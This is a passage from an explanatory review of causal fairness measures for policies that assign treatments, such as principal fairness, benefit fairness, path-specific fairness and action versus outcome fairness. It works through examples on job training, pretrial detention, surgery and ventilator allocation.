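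Its main example is diabetes screening, with risk estimates from a survey of about 15,000 American adults. Researchers have recommended screening everyone whose risk is at least 1.5%. That policy would screen 81% of Asian Americans and 69% of white Americans, because diabetes is more common among Asian Americans (11% against 9%). Among people who do not have diabetes, the screening rates would be 79% and 67%, so the policy also fails to equalize false positive rates. To screen 75% of both groups, doctors would have to raise the threshold to 2.2% for Asian Americans and lower it to 1% for white Americans. Some Asian Americans at fairly high risk would then go untested, and some white Americans would have a test that is not worth the trouble. Tests are not scarce in this example, so nobody gains from the change.

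The paper proves that, for almost every combination of risk distributions, a policy that does what is best for each person will violate both demographic parity and equal false positive rates. The dispute matters in practice, since a 2019 Idaho bill would have required pretrial risk assessments to have equal error rates across groups, though it did not pass.

Equalizing the responder rates has a similar drawback. Suppose Groups C and D have 300 members each. Under the office's policy, 450 people take the course and 210 of them get jobs because of it. With the same number of places, the office can equalize the true positive rates only by taking 50 places from members of Group D, who each have a 40% chance of gaining a job from the course, and giving them to members of Group C, who each have a 20% chance. Both rates are then 83%, but only 200 people get jobs because of the course. That is 10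 fewer than before, and the 50 members of Group D who lose their places could fairly ask for a justification.

On the other hand, expected benefit is an average over people who look alike in the office's records, so it depends on which features the office records. Group D may be as varied as Group C, but the office may have no information that distinguishes its members. At a threshold of 0.3 this works in Group D's favour, since everyone in the group gets a place. But if places are scarcer and the office raises the threshold to 0.5, it will still reach 75% of Group C's responders but none of Group D's, even though both groups have the same number of responders and face the same threshold. Kallus and Zhou regard such gaps as a problem because the agency usually decides which features to use.

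The diabetes argument is less persuasive here. It assumes that the estimates are the best guide to each person's interests, but an office that knows little about Group D could improve its estimates by collecting better information about the group. That is a more sensible remedy than changing the thresholds, which would send more of the group's members on the course without making it easier to find the ones who would benefit.

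A second objection concerns why benefits differ. Kallus and Zhou describe two ways in which job training could be less effective for one racial group. Employers might discriminate against its members, so that better skills or more applications do not lead to offers. Or its members might tend to look for work in occupations where the programme's help with job search is not what they need. A policy that sends fewer members of the group on the course would look the same in both cases, but in the first it would deny training to people who already face discrimination. According to *A Unifying Human-Centered AI Fairness Framework* (2025), critics of infra-marginality arguments object more generally that these arguments neglect barriers such as racism, sexism and economic inequality, which cause many of the differences between groups.

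Defenders of a single threshold can accept this and still question whether equal error rates would help. If employers discriminate, sending more people on a course that does not get them hired does little for them. It may be better to act against the discrimination or offer a programme that works despite it. The objection to a single threshold is stronger if the course has value beyond the recorded outcome, or if society owes extra help to people it has treated badly, even when that help achieves less. Kallus and Zhou mention a large trial of support for very poor households in which the poorest seemed to gain least in lasting income. Someone who prioritises the worst-off might still want to serve them first.

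Kallus and Zhou also argue for the responder rates more directly, from the philosophical idea that people have a claim to a decision if they stand to gain from it. On this view, a responder with an expected benefit of 0.2 has as strong a claim as one with 0.6, since each would get a job because of the course. But neither the office nor the responder knows that they are one, and people may reasonably disagree about whether someone can have a claim based on a fact that nobody can discover.

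*Insufficiently Justified Disparate Impact* (2023) proposes a middle position, in which a gap in error rates counts as unfair only if it exceeds an allowance. The allowance depends on how much the groups' base rates differ, after weighing the value of equal error rates against the overall benefit to society. A similar rule for treatments could use average benefit in place of the base rate, but the averages are equal in the example of Groups C and D, so the entire gap would still count as unfair.

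Ordinary people also seem to care about what causes differences between groups. In *Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems*, Tong, Jung and colleagues (2026) asked 85 participants about a hypothetical medical model, varying how well it performed for each group and how much training data it had on each. Participants' beliefs about why the groups differed influenced their judgments, and they did not equate fairness with equal statistics. This small study of opinions about one scenario cannot show which view is right, but it suggests that if an institution publishes a gap without explaining it, people will supply their own explanations.

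Kallus and Zhou present their measures mainly as a way to find disparities worth investigating, and they leave open whether an institution should correct them. That seems the most defensible use of the measures. An auditor who finds a gap can check whether the policy applied the same threshold to both groups, and whether additional features would separate likely responders from others in the group that is missing out. If expected benefits vary more within that group once the features are added, the old policy was passing over people whom the office could have identified. If they do not, the auditor still has to find out why the treatment works differently for the two groups, which cannot be determined from error rates.

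## Equal treatment for people whom a decision would affect alike

The true negative rate for treatments puts everyone who is not a responder into one category. The rate could therefore be the same for two groups even if an employment office gave its spare places to people who would fail either way in one group and to people who would succeed anyway in the other. In *Principal Fairness for Human and Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Imai and Jiang (2020) proposed comparing treatment rates within each response type instead. Their idea is that a decision-maker should not discriminate among people whom the decision would affect in the same way.

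### Principal fairness

Imai and Jiang explain the measure with a judge who decides whether to detain or release an arrestee until trial. The bad outcome is a new crime before the case ends. They do not assume that jail makes crime impossible, so there are four types of arrestee. They invented the numbers in the table as an example.

| Type | If released | If detained | Group A: people (detained) | Group B: people (detained) | Detention rate in both groups |
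|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | No new crime | No new crime | 150 (30) | 200 (40) | 20% |
| Preventable | New crime | No new crime | 140 (70) | 160 (80) | 50% |
| Dangerous | New crime | New crime | 150 (120) | 100 (80) | 80% |
| Backlash | No new crime | New crime | 60 (30) | 40 (20) | 50% |

A policy satisfies principal fairness if it treats people of the same response type at the same rate in each group:

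P(treated | response type, group) is the same for every group, for each response type.

This judge meets the condition but detains 50% of Group A and 44% of Group B. The rates differ because a larger share of Group A's arrestees are dangerous (30% versus 20% in Group B) and a smaller share are safe (30% versus 40%).

The job-training policy also satisfies principal fairness, and it fails the other measures for the same reason.

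| Measure | Group A | Group B | Satisfied? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principal fairness: treatment rate of responders / succeed either way / fail either way | 60% / 20% / 30% | 60% / 20% / 30% | Yes |
| Demographic parity: treatment rate of everyone | 31% | 40% | No |
| Observed equalized odds: treatment rate of people who found a job / did not | 35.5% / 23.7% | 63.6% / 21.4% | No |
| Counterfactual equalized odds: treatment rate of people who would find no job without the course / would find one | 42% / 20% | 45% / 20% | No |

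A group's overall treatment rate is an average of the rates for the three types, weighted by how common each type is:

Group A: 0.20 × 60% + 0.50 × 20% + 0.30 × 30% = 31%

Group B: 0.40 × 60% + 0.20 × 20% + 0.40 × 30% = 40%

If Group A had Group B's mix of types, the office would treat 40% of Group A too. The other two measures also average over several types, and the groups differ in the mix of types being averaged.

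### When the measures agree

Imai and Jiang prove that if both groups have the same mix of response types, a policy that satisfies principal fairness also satisfies demographic parity, equalized odds and predictive parity for the observed outcome. If monotonicity also holds, a policy that satisfies all three measures also satisfies principal fairness.

Principal fairness implies counterfactual equalized odds under a weaker condition, which is that the treatment works equally often in each group among people with the same baseline outcome. The job-training example fails this condition because, among people who would otherwise stay out of work, the course would help 40% in Group A and 50% in Group B. The two measures are equivalent if everyone has the same outcome under treatment, for example if nobody can commit a crime in jail. In data from a pretrial experiment, Imai and Jiang found that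 arrestees do commit some crimes in jail.

Groups rarely have the same mix of types. Imai and Jiang assume that race itself makes nobody more dangerous, and attribute any difference to other causes, such as the legacy of slavery and Jim Crow laws, parents' circumstances and a person's own experiences. Among people alike in all these respects, racial groups would have the same mix of types, and the measures would agree. But they warn against comparing only such people for this reason. A court that compared arrestees only with others from the same neighbourhood could discriminate by neighbourhood, which may amount to discriminating by race.

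Principal fairness also depends on the choice of outcome. A policy may treat responders equally if the outcome is a job within six months but unequally if it is a job within two years, because the responders are not the same people.

### Estimating treatment rates for each type

An office can't see anyone's response type, but it can estimate the treatment rate for each type if it assumes unconfoundedness and monotonicity. Let m₀ be the share of a group that would find work if nobody took the course, and m₁ the share that would if everybody did. Unconfoundedness allows the office to estimate both. Under monotonicity, anyone who found work without the course would also have found it with the course, and anyone who took the course and found no work would not have found it without the course either. People who succeed either way therefore make up m₀ of the group, people who fail either way make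 up 1 − m₁, and responders make up the remaining m₁ − m₀.

| Type | Share of the group | Treatment rate | Group A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responders | m₁ − m₀ | (share who found a job − m₀) / (m₁ − m₀) | (62 − 50) / (70 − 50) = 60% |
| Succeed either way | m₀ | 1 − (share untreated and with a job) / m₀ | 1 − 40/50 = 20% |
| Fail either way | 1 − m₁ | (share treated and without a job) / (1 − m₁) | 9/30 = 30% |

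So the office can recover the totals in the job-training table.

The formulas fail if the course harms some people, and an analyst then needs another assumption about how the two potential outcomes are related. *Beyond principal ignorability* (2026), a statistics paper that is not about fairness, uses a number for the strength of this association among people with the same features, where 1 means that the outcomes are unrelated. If 50% of such people succeed without a treatment and 70% with it, monotonicity implies that the treatment helps 20% and harms nobody. If the outcomes are unrelated, it helps 0.5 × 0.7 = 35% and harms 0.5 × 0.3 = 15%. An analyst can try a range of values and report whether the conclusion about fairness changes.

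Unconfoundedness may also fail. In *Auditing Fairness under Unobserved Confounding*, Byun, Sam and colleagues (2024) studied the narrower question of whether patients who would do badly without Paxlovid, a COVID-19 drug, were equally likely to get it in each racial group. Records from before the drug existed show how patients fared without it, so they give an unbiased estimate of baseline risk. With this estimate, the researchers could calculate a range for each group's treatment rate even if doctors had relied on unrecorded information. They found a racial inequity that unrecorded factors could explain only if they were stronger than important recorded ones.

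Ichino, Mealli and Viviens (2025), in *Do Test Scores Help Teachers Give Better Track Advice to Students?*, applied principal fairness to Dutch schools. Primary teachers recommend each pupil for a vocational or academic track in secondary school. If a pupil then reaches a national cutoff on a standardized test, the teacher must consider recommending a more demanding track. Chance largely determines whether a pupil scores exactly at the cutoff or one point below it, so comparing these pupils shows how the opportunity to revise a recommendation after seeing the score affects teachers' advice. The data covered 197,527 pupils whom teachers could have moved up. The responders are pupils who would graduate from a higher track only if their teacher recommended it.

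Giving teachers test scores raised the share of responders who got the higher recommendation by at least 6 percentage points. It also raised the share by at least 7 points among pupils who could not complete the higher track, and those pupils later had to change schools or classes. Among pupils who could complete the higher track, teachers without the scores were less likely to recommend it to immigrants than to natives, and less likely to recommend it to pupils from poorer families than to other pupils. Access to the scores improved the position of both groups. The direction of these effects is more certain than their size, because the share of responders among the pupils could be between 4% and 68%.

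### Building principal fairness into a new policy

To design a policy that satisfies principal fairness, an office can count each person as a fraction of each type. Suppose that among 100 people with the same features, an estimated 30% are responders, 50% succeed either way and 20% fail either way. A policy that treats all of them then treats 30 responders, 50 people who succeed either way and 20 who fail either way. Imai and Jiang express a policy's treatment rate for type r in each group as a weighted average:

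P(treated | type r, group) = E[w_r(X)·π(X) | group], where w_r(X) = P(type r | X, group) / P(type r | group)

The office can then search for the policy with the highest value among those whose rates match across groups. Imai and Jiang leave algorithms for this search to later work.

A lottery in which everyone has the same chance always satisfies principal fairness. Satisfying it while choosing people well is harder. Under the conditions of the theorem by Nilforoshan and colleagues, any policy that satisfies principal fairness is almost always worse than some other policy on both graduation and diversity.

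### Changing the decision or changing the group

Principal fairness depends on how a different decision would affect the same person. Counterfactual fairness requires that the decision stay the same if the person were in a different group. Imai and Jiang show with an example that a rule can satisfy either one and fail the other.

In the example, each arrestee's score is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. An arrestee's chance of belonging to Group 1 equals their score, so Group 1 has higher scores on average. However, changing someone's group would not change their score. The score is unrelated to response type, and both groups have the same mix of types, so the last two columns apply to each response type separately.

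| Detain if the score is at least | Rate if everyone belonged to Group 1 | Rate if everyone belonged to Group 0 | Actual rate in Group 1 | Actual rate in Group 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 in Group 1, 0.4 in Group 0 | 20% | 60% | 36% | 36% |
| 0.4 in both groups | 60% | 60% | 84% | 36% |

The rule with two cutoffs satisfies principal fairness but not counterfactual fairness. An arrestee with a score of 0.5 is jailed in Group 0 but released in Group 1, which most people would call discrimination. The rule still satisfies principal fairness because that measure compares only averages. The rule with one cutoff violates principal fairness because it detains a far larger share of Group 1 than of Group 0, based on a score that does not predict what detention would do. It satisfies counterfactual fairness because nobody's group influences their score.

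Counterfactual fairness also requires people to agree on what it means to change someone's race. Nilforoshan and colleagues note that researchers sometimes avoid this problem by changing only how a decision-maker perceives a person's race, for example by putting a different name on a job application. Principal fairness requires no such change, which Imai and Jiang see as an advantage.

Researchers are nevertheless extending counterfactual fairness to sequences of decisions. *Counterfactually Fair Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Data Preprocessing* (2025) presents a method that must estimate, before each decision, what a person's record would be by then if they had belonged to another group. The method stores each estimate because the next one depends on it. *A Distribution Mapping Approach to Counterfactually Fair Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents an algorithm and proves upper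 bounds on how unfair the resulting policy can be and how far it can fall short of the best policy.

### Benefit fairness

Plecko and Bareinboim (2023), in *Causal Fairness for Outcome Control*, object that principal fairness depends on something the decision-maker cannot know. They prove that without monotonicity, data cannot show whether a policy satisfies principal fairness, just as data cannot show the responder error rates. Monotonicity is doubtful for a treatment such as surgery, which kills some patients. Even where it holds, a doctor cannot identify the patients whom surgery would save, but can estimate the expected benefit for patients with the same features.

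They therefore propose benefit fairness, which requires a policy to treat people with the same expected benefit at the same rate in each group:

P(treated | expected benefit = δ, group) is the same for every group, at each level δ.

The main example is an imaginary cancer clinic where the good outcome is survival for two years. Illness severity w runs from 0 to 1, and surgery raises a patient's chance of survival by w/3, regardless of sex. Half of the patients are men, and they tend to be more severely ill than the women. The clinic operates on every patient whose severity is above one half. This rule doesn't use a patient's sex, but it selects 75% of men and 25% of women. Of the patients whom surgery would save, the clinic operates on seven eighths of the men but only half of the women. The women in this group are more likely than the men to have mild illness. Surgery saves few mildly ill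 patients, and the clinic cannot tell which ones it would save.

The rule satisfies benefit fairness but violates principal fairness. In this model, it saves 250 lives for every 1,000 men and 1,000 women. To operate on equal shares of the men and women whom surgery would save, without changing the total number of operations, the clinic would have to raise the cutoff to about 0.65 for men and lower it to about 0.35 for women. It would then operate on 72% of such patients in each group but save only 241 lives.

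When places are scarce, the allocation algorithm works as follows.

1. Estimate the expected benefit for every combination of recorded features, including the protected attribute.
2. If there are enough places for everyone with a positive expected benefit, treat them all.
3. Otherwise, rank people by expected benefit and find the cutoff at which the places run out.
4. Treat everyone above the cutoff.
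5. Hold a lottery for the remaining places among people exactly at the cutoff, with the same chance of winning in each group.

Suppose the employment office had 100 places and its records allowed it to sort the 200 jobseekers into three levels of expected benefit.

| Expected benefit | Group A: people | Group B: people | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10 | 50 | Treat all 60 |
| 0.3 | 30 | 50 | Treat half by lottery |
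| 0.1 | 60 | 0 | Treat nobody |

The lottery matters for fairness because an office could otherwise give all 40 remaining places to one group without losing any jobs. Even with the lottery, the policy reaches 47.5% of the responders in Group A and about 81% of those in Group B, so it violates principal fairness.

Plecko and Bareinboim prove that no policy with the same information and number of places achieves a better average outcome than this algorithm. The reason is that a policy's value can be written as

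V(π) = E[Y(0)] + E[π(X)·τ(X)].

A policy affects only the last term, which is largest when the places go to the people with the highest τ(X). The lottery does not change this sum because all its entrants have the same expected benefit.

So an institution that cares only about the average outcome can satisfy benefit fairness without lowering that average. The theorem does not apply to an institution with other goals. A college willing to have fewer graduates in exchange for more diversity would use a lower cutoff for the under-represented group, which violates benefit fairness. The theorem also assumes the expected benefit is known, but in practice an institution has to estimate it, usually by assuming unconfoundedness.

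Benefit fairness can also be too easy to satisfy. If no member of one group has exactly the same expected benefit as a member of another, there is nobody to compare, and any policy passes. Lear and Zhang (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Learning Long-term Fair Policies*, solve this with a graded measure that also counts people with similar benefits. For each pair of people from different groups, it takes the difference in their chances of treatment and multiplies it by

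ε / (ε + difference in expected benefit),

where ε is a small number chosen by the user. With ε = 0.01, a difference in treatment counts half if the two benefits differ by 0.01, and about a tenth if they differ by 0.1. The final score is the average over all pairs. It isn't zero even for a policy that satisfies benefit fairness exactly, so it is more useful for comparing policies than for passing or failing one.

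Lear and Zhang also studied repeated decisions, in which each loan changes a borrower's later qualifications. They show that if the groups differ in how much their members benefit, decisions cannot both satisfy benefit fairness and give the groups the same direct gain. In lending simulations, a stronger penalty for violating benefit fairness reduced the gap in direct gains, but adding the penalty tended to lower the bank's profit.

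### When discrimination lowers the benefit

Principal fairness and benefit fairness share the premise that the effect of a treatment is a fair basis for assigning it. That premise is questionable when other people's discrimination determines the effect.

Suppose that Groups A and B have 100 jobseekers each, none of whom would find work without a training course. The course teaches both groups equally well, and if employers looked only at skills, it would get 40 people in each group a job. But most employers ignore the training of people from Group B, so only 10 of its members would get a job. The other 30 would be responders in a fair labour market, but in the actual one they would stay unemployed with or without the course.

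The office has 60 places. It satisfies principal fairness if it treats 60% of responders and 20% of people who fail either way, which gives Group A 36 places and Group B 24. If employers did not discriminate, the same rates would give each group 36. Benefit fairness is harsher for Group B if the office has no features that separate likely responders from others. Everyone in Group A then has an expected benefit of 0.4 and everyone in Group B has 0.1, so the allocation algorithm gives all 60 places to Group A.

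Imai and Jiang describe response types as characteristics that people have before the decision and that the judge or office cannot change. That is true, but employers can change them, and so can the police if the outcome is an arrest. Imai and Jiang recognise that discrimination can make response types differ between races, but their measure still compares people by the types they have now.

Plecko and Bareinboim address the problem directly by asking why the average benefit differs between groups. They divide the difference into three parts:

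E[τ(X) | group 1] − E[τ(X) | group 0] = direct + indirect + spurious

The direct part is the effect of group membership on the benefit when all other features stay the same, as when employers respond differently to equally qualified applicants. The indirect part comes through features that group membership influences. The spurious part comes from features that are associated with group membership but not caused by it. In the cancer clinic example, women's average benefit is 1/9 lower than men's. The whole difference is indirect because it comes from the severity of the illness. Women have regular screening, so doctors find their cancer earlier, when it is less severe.

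The institution then decides which parts are unfair and can remove them in one of two ways. One is to replace each person's expected benefit with the benefit they would have had without the unfair influence, and then apply the algorithm to the adjusted numbers. Plecko and Bareinboim call the resulting condition causal benefit fairness. The employment office would assume a benefit of 0.4 for everyone and give each group 30 places. With the unadjusted numbers, 60 people from Group A take the course and 24 of them get jobs. With the adjusted numbers, only 15 people get jobs, 12 from Group A and 3 from Group B, because the adjustment corrects the office's list but does not stop employers from discriminating.

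In the cancer clinic, the adjustment seems hard to defend. In Plecko and Bareinboim's example, the clinicians judge the difference in severity unfair and calculate how ill each woman would be if doctors had found her cancer as late as a man's. They then count a woman's severity of 0.3 as 0.71. If the clinic operates on half of each sex by this method, it saves about 232 lives instead of 250. It would choose this woman over a man with a severity of 0.6, although surgery helps him twice as much. By the paper's theorem, the adjusted policy is the best one in an imagined world without the unfair influence, but that does not make it best for the clinic's actual patients.

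The adjustment is easier to justify if the course has value that the recorded outcome does not measure, for example if members of Group B later find a fairer employer.

The other way is to keep the actual benefits but set a different cutoff for each group, so that the gap in treatment rates stays within a limit. With a limit of 20 percentage points, the clinic would operate on men with an expected benefit above 0.21 and women with one above 0.12, which selects 60% of men and 40% of women. Plecko and Bareinboim show that the two methods choose the same people if the adjustment preserves everyone's rank within their group and the limit equals the gap that the adjusted policy would produce. The imagined world then determines only how many places each group gets, which an institution could debate openly without the causal calculation. *Identifying the desert decision rule to assess and achieve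 fairness* (2026) takes a similar approach in one extension of its framework, where the decision-maker states in advance how much extra support a disadvantaged group should receive.

The causal calculation also needs strong assumptions. The analyst must know which features group membership influences and which are only associated with it, and no unrecorded factor must distort these relationships. Adjusting the benefit of individuals requires further assumptions. For example, the clinic assumes that later diagnosis would make all women more ill without changing their order of severity.

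### Ventilators in intensive care

Plecko and Bareinboim tested their methods on the records of 50,827 intensive care patients at a Boston hospital, 10.6% of whom went on a mechanical ventilator within two days. They left out patients who were ventilated on arrival. The outcome was how close a patient's blood oxygen came to a stable level in the three hours after ventilation began. For patients who were never ventilated, they used the three hours starting at the twelfth hour after admission.

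The researchers found that women were less likely than men to be ventilated at every level of expected benefit. They then simulated two new policies with the same number of ventilators. The next table splits the gap between men's and women's treatment rates, in percentage points, into three parts. Severity of illness accounts for the indirect part and age for the spurious part.

| Policy | Men's rate minus women's | Direct | Indirect | Spurious |
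|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual practice | 2.2 | 1.6 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Benefit fairness | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Benefit fairness, with the direct effect of sex on the benefit removed | 0.7 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.2 |

Benefit fairness removed most of the direct effect of sex. The rest came mainly from men being more severely ill, which few people would call unfair to women. The further adjustment made little difference.

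The result gives the hospital reason to review its practice, but it is weak evidence of discrimination. The analysis used only age, sex, breathing rate, blood oxygen pressure and a general score of organ failure, and doctors surely consider more. A short-term change in blood oxygen is also a limited measure of what a ventilator does for a patient.

Dividing a gap into its causes can still reveal something that the total gap does not show. According to the review *Causal Graph Neural Networks for Healthcare* (2025), Plecko and colleagues compared intensive care deaths between Black and white Americans, and between Indigenous and non-Indigenous Australians. The mortality gap ran in opposite directions in the two countries, but the underlying causes were consistent.

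### Policies for a fairer imagined world

An earlier method corrects the whole population from which a policy learns, instead of only the expected benefit. Nabi, Malinsky and Shpitser (2018), in *Learning Optimal Fair Policies*, explain it with a child-welfare hotline, where a screener decides whether to send a caseworker to a family. Race should not affect this decision directly, but it may be acceptable for race to affect it through behaviour that is associated with race and predicts abuse. Race should also not affect whether the authorities separate a child from its family, either directly or through the screener's decision.

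The influence of race along some routes but not others is called a path-specific effect. For the direct route from race to the decision, it is

E[A(s, M(s′))] − E[A(s′)].

Here A is the decision, s and s′ are two races, and M stands for the features through which race may legitimately affect the decision. The first term is the average decision if everyone had race s but kept the features they would have had with race s′. The second is the average decision if everyone had race s′ and the features they would have had with it. The difference is the effect of race on the decision when those features are held fixed.

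The method has four steps.

1. Policymakers, lawyers or the public decide which paths are unacceptable.
2. Analysts estimate the effects along those paths from past records.
3. They find the "fair world", the statistical description of the population that is as close as possible to the actual data but in which these effects are zero.
4. They learn the policy with the best average outcome in that world.

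Nabi and colleagues change only their models of race and of the features M. They do not change how outcomes arise, because a hotline does not control that. They prove that the unacceptable effects stay at zero in the corrected population, whatever policy the institution then chooses.

New callers come from the actual world, however, so the policy cannot use their actual race or values of M. It must either average over these features or replace them with random draws from the fair world, and both options lose information about the individual. If M is a defendant's criminal record, for example, a rule that averages over it treats a person with ten convictions like someone of the same age and gender with none. Nabi and colleagues acknowledge this loss and say that finding a general method to avoid it is an open problem.

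In a test with artificial data on 5,000 people who each faced two successive decisions, the average outcome, where higher is better, was 4.8 under past practice, 7.2 under the best unrestricted policy and 6.1 under the best fair one. The fair policy therefore achieved about half of the unrestricted policy's improvement over past practice. A different learning method gave a similar result.

They also applied the method to the COMPAS records of 5,278 defendants, treating a score of 7 or more as a decision to jail someone. Releasing a person who did not reoffend counted as +1, jailing anyone as −1, and releasing a person who reoffended as −θ. For most values of θ, the fair policy had a smaller racial gap in jail rates than the unrestricted one, although it did not close the gap. Both policies jailed fewer people than the score cutoff would have when θ was between 2 and 3, and more when θ was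 above 3. The number of people jailed therefore depended heavily on θ, which the researchers made up for illustration.

The method needs a correct causal diagram, enough recorded features to estimate the effects along each path, and accurate models of race and M. *Pragmatic Fairness* (2023) criticises it for complex counterfactual calculations and for relying on an imagined change of race, and proposes asking instead what an institution can achieve with the actions it has. Later work has made parts of the approach more practical. *Fair Risk Minimization under Causal Path-Specific Effect Constraints* (Nabi and Benkeser, 2024) derives exact formulas that adjust the ordinary prediction to give the best prediction under such a constraint.

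Majumdar, Gupta and colleagues (2025) apply path-specific effects to loan terms in *A Causal Framework to Measure and Mitigate Non-binary Treatment Discrimination*. If a bank gives a woman a short loan at high interest, they estimate the terms she would have received as a man with the same salary and savings, and whether she would have repaid on those terms. If she defaulted on the actual loan but would have repaid the other one, the bank's terms caused the default, and a model trained on the bank's records would wrongly count her as a bad risk. Their analysis of four widely used loan datasets found signs of such disparities. It assumes that no unrecorded factor affects both the terms and repayment.

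Path-specific fairness can also restrict a policy far more than its supporters intend. In the college example of Nilforoshan and colleagues, an admissions office might accept race's effect on preparation for college but object to its effect on test scores through unequal access to coaching. If the office requires that changing race along this path would not alter the chance of admission for applicants with any given record, it has to admit everyone with the same probability. If it also recorded age, which race does not affect, it could base admission on age but still not on test scores. The office could use test scores if race shifted every applicant's score by the same amount. For example, if the shift were 50 points, it could use two cutoffs 50 points apart.

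This result applies when the rule must hold separately for each set of applicants with identical records. Some versions, including the one in the earlier work on prediction that Nabi and colleagues built on, require only that the effects cancel out on average. These versions do not force a lottery, but Nilforoshan and colleagues find that another policy would typically still produce both more graduates and more diversity.

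## Equal access to treatment and equal results from it

In the job-training example, the office treats 40% of Group B but only 31% of Group A, so members of Group A could complain that they have less access to the course. Members of Group B could complain that they are still less likely to have a job after six months. Without the course, 50 people in Group A and 20 in Group B would have a job by then. Under the office's policy, the numbers are 62 and 44, so the gap falls from 30 percentage points to 18.

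The complaint about access appeals to action fairness, which is equality between groups in the treatments that a policy assigns. The complaint about results appeals to outcome fairness, which is equality in the results those treatments produce. Frauen, Melnychuk and Feuerriegel (2023), in *Fair Off-Policy Learning from Observational Data*, define both for policies learned from past records, although they call outcome fairness "value fairness". In their version, action fairness is demographic parity applied to treatments. Outcome fairness compares each group's average outcome under the policy,

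V_g(π) = E[Y(π(X)) | group g],

and allows a difference up to a limit that the decision-maker chooses.

One could also compare what the policy adds to each group's outcome, as Viviano and Bradic (2020), in *Fair Policy Targeting*, do:

W_g(π) = E[(Y(1) − Y(0))·π(X) | group g].

The office's policy adds 12 jobs per 100 people in Group A and 24 in Group B. It therefore favours Group B by 12 points on gains, while Group A remains 18 points ahead on final outcomes. A simple equation connects the two:

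V_A − V_B = baseline gap − (W_B − W_A) = 30 − (24 − 12) = 18.

Equal gains would leave the baseline gap unchanged, so the office can close it only by giving Group B larger gains.

The next table shows what happens if the office divides the same 71 places differently. When a group gets more or fewer places, the treatment rates of its three response types rise or fall in proportion. The numbers are averages, so they may not be whole.

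| Aim | Places: Group A | Places: Group B | Jobs: Group A | Jobs: Group B | Gap in points | Total jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current policy | 31 | 40 | 62 | 44 | 18 | 106 |
| Equal treatment rates | 35.5 | 35.5 | 63.7 | 41.3 | 22.4 | 105.0 |
| Equal gains | 43.2 | 27.8 | 66.7 | 36.7 | 30 | 103.4 |
| Equal final outcomes | 12.8 | 58.2 | 54.9 | 54.9 | 0 | 109.9 |

Treating both groups at equal rates widens the gap to about 22 points and reduces the number of jobs by about one, because a place leads to 0.6 jobs in Group B and only 0.39 in Group A. To equalize final outcomes, the office must treat 58% of Group B and 13% of Group A, which severely violates action fairness. In this case the total number of jobs rises, because the group that is behind also gains more from each place. If it gained less, closing the gap would reduce the number of jobs.

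### When one policy can achieve both

*Double Fairness Policy Learning* (Bian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) works out when a policy can satisfy both aims exactly. It compares people who have the same recorded features but belong to different groups. Action fairness means that these people have the same chance of treatment, and outcome fairness means that they have the same expected outcome. Action fairness does not require equal treatment rates overall. A policy that ignores gender satisfies it automatically but, like the cancer clinic's rule, may still treat far more men than women.

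The condition is easy to derive. Among people with the same features, let d₀ be the difference between the groups' average outcomes if nobody is treated, and d₁ the difference if everybody is. A policy that treats both groups with probability p produces a difference of

(1 − p)·d₀ + p·d₁.

This can equal zero only if d₀ and d₁ have opposite signs or one of them is zero. So the group that does worse without the treatment must do at least as well as the other group when both are treated. Unless the groups have equal outcomes under both actions, the required probability is p = d₀/(d₀ − d₁), so the institution cannot choose how many people to treat.

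The job-training example fails this condition if the office has no information that distinguishes people within a group. Group B's success rate is 30 points lower than the other group's if nobody takes the course and 10 points lower if everybody does (60% against 70%), so treating both groups at the same rate cannot give them the same results. If the office treated the groups at different rates and had enough places, it could give both the same success rate, anywhere from 50% to 60%.

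Even when a policy can satisfy both aims, adopting it can also be a bad idea. Suppose a course raises women's chance of finding a job from 40% to 70% and men's from 50% to 60%. The only policy that satisfies both aims gives the course to half of each group by lottery, and 55% of women and 55% of men then find work. If the course is free and has room for everyone, giving it to everyone would raise those rates by 15 percentage points for women and 5 for men.

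### Learning a fair policy from past records

A method for learning a policy needs an objective to maximise, a fairness constraint and an estimate of what each candidate policy would achieve. Frauen and colleagues allow any of three techniques for the estimate, all of which require unconfoundedness. The direct method predicts each person's outcome under both actions and averages the predictions for the actions the policy would assign. The other two are weighting of past cases and doubly robust estimation.

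Their own method has two steps. To achieve action fairness, it first converts people's features into a summary that contains as little information as possible about their group. One neural network produces the summary, a second uses it to predict the outcome, and a third uses it to predict the person's group. The first network is trained to make the second's predictions accurate and the third's inaccurate. If the summary is unrelated to group, any policy that uses only the summary will treat the groups at equal rates.

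The second step chooses the policy. To limit the gap in results, it maximises

estimated average outcome − λ·|V₁ − V₀|,

where a larger λ puts more weight on equality. To give priority to the worse-off group, it instead maximises the lower of V₀ and V₁, which is called max-min fairness. The guarantee is that, with high probability, the true value of the objective is not far below the estimated one. The margin shrinks roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the number of records, and it is wider when one group is small.

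Frauen and colleagues also prove that max-min fairness by itself may not change which policy is chosen. If a policy can take group membership into account and places are unlimited, the best policy for everyone is also the best for each group, so no other policy can raise the lower average. Giving priority to the group with the lower average matters when the groups must share one rule or compete for places.

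The method was tested on 3,000 artificial cases modelled on lending, where higher outcomes are better. The ranges in the table cover results from the three estimation techniques.

| Policy | Average outcome | Group 0 | Group 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted | 1.24 | 0.74 | 1.46 |
| Action fairness | 1.01–1.02 | 0.01–0.02 | 1.43–1.45 |
| Action fairness and a penalty on the gap | 0.86–0.87 | 0.32–0.61 | 0.99–1.11 |
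| Action fairness and max-min fairness | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.73 |

Action fairness eliminated nearly all of the worse-off group's outcome without improving the better-off group's. Adding max-min fairness brought the worse-off group back to 0.73, about what it had under the unrestricted policy, but halved the better-off group's outcome, so neither group did better than it would have with no fairness requirement.

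The effects were much smaller on real data from Oregon, where in 2008 the state offered free public health insurance to about 30,000 uninsured low-income adults. The aim was to assign insurance to reduce people's medical costs without discriminating by gender. Action fairness cut the correlation between gender and the policy's recommendations from 0.129 to 0.015, and lowered the average value from 0.137 to 0.130. Men had the lower value, which was 0.101 under the unrestricted policy and 0.100 under max-min fairness.

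### Choosing the least unfair of the efficient policies

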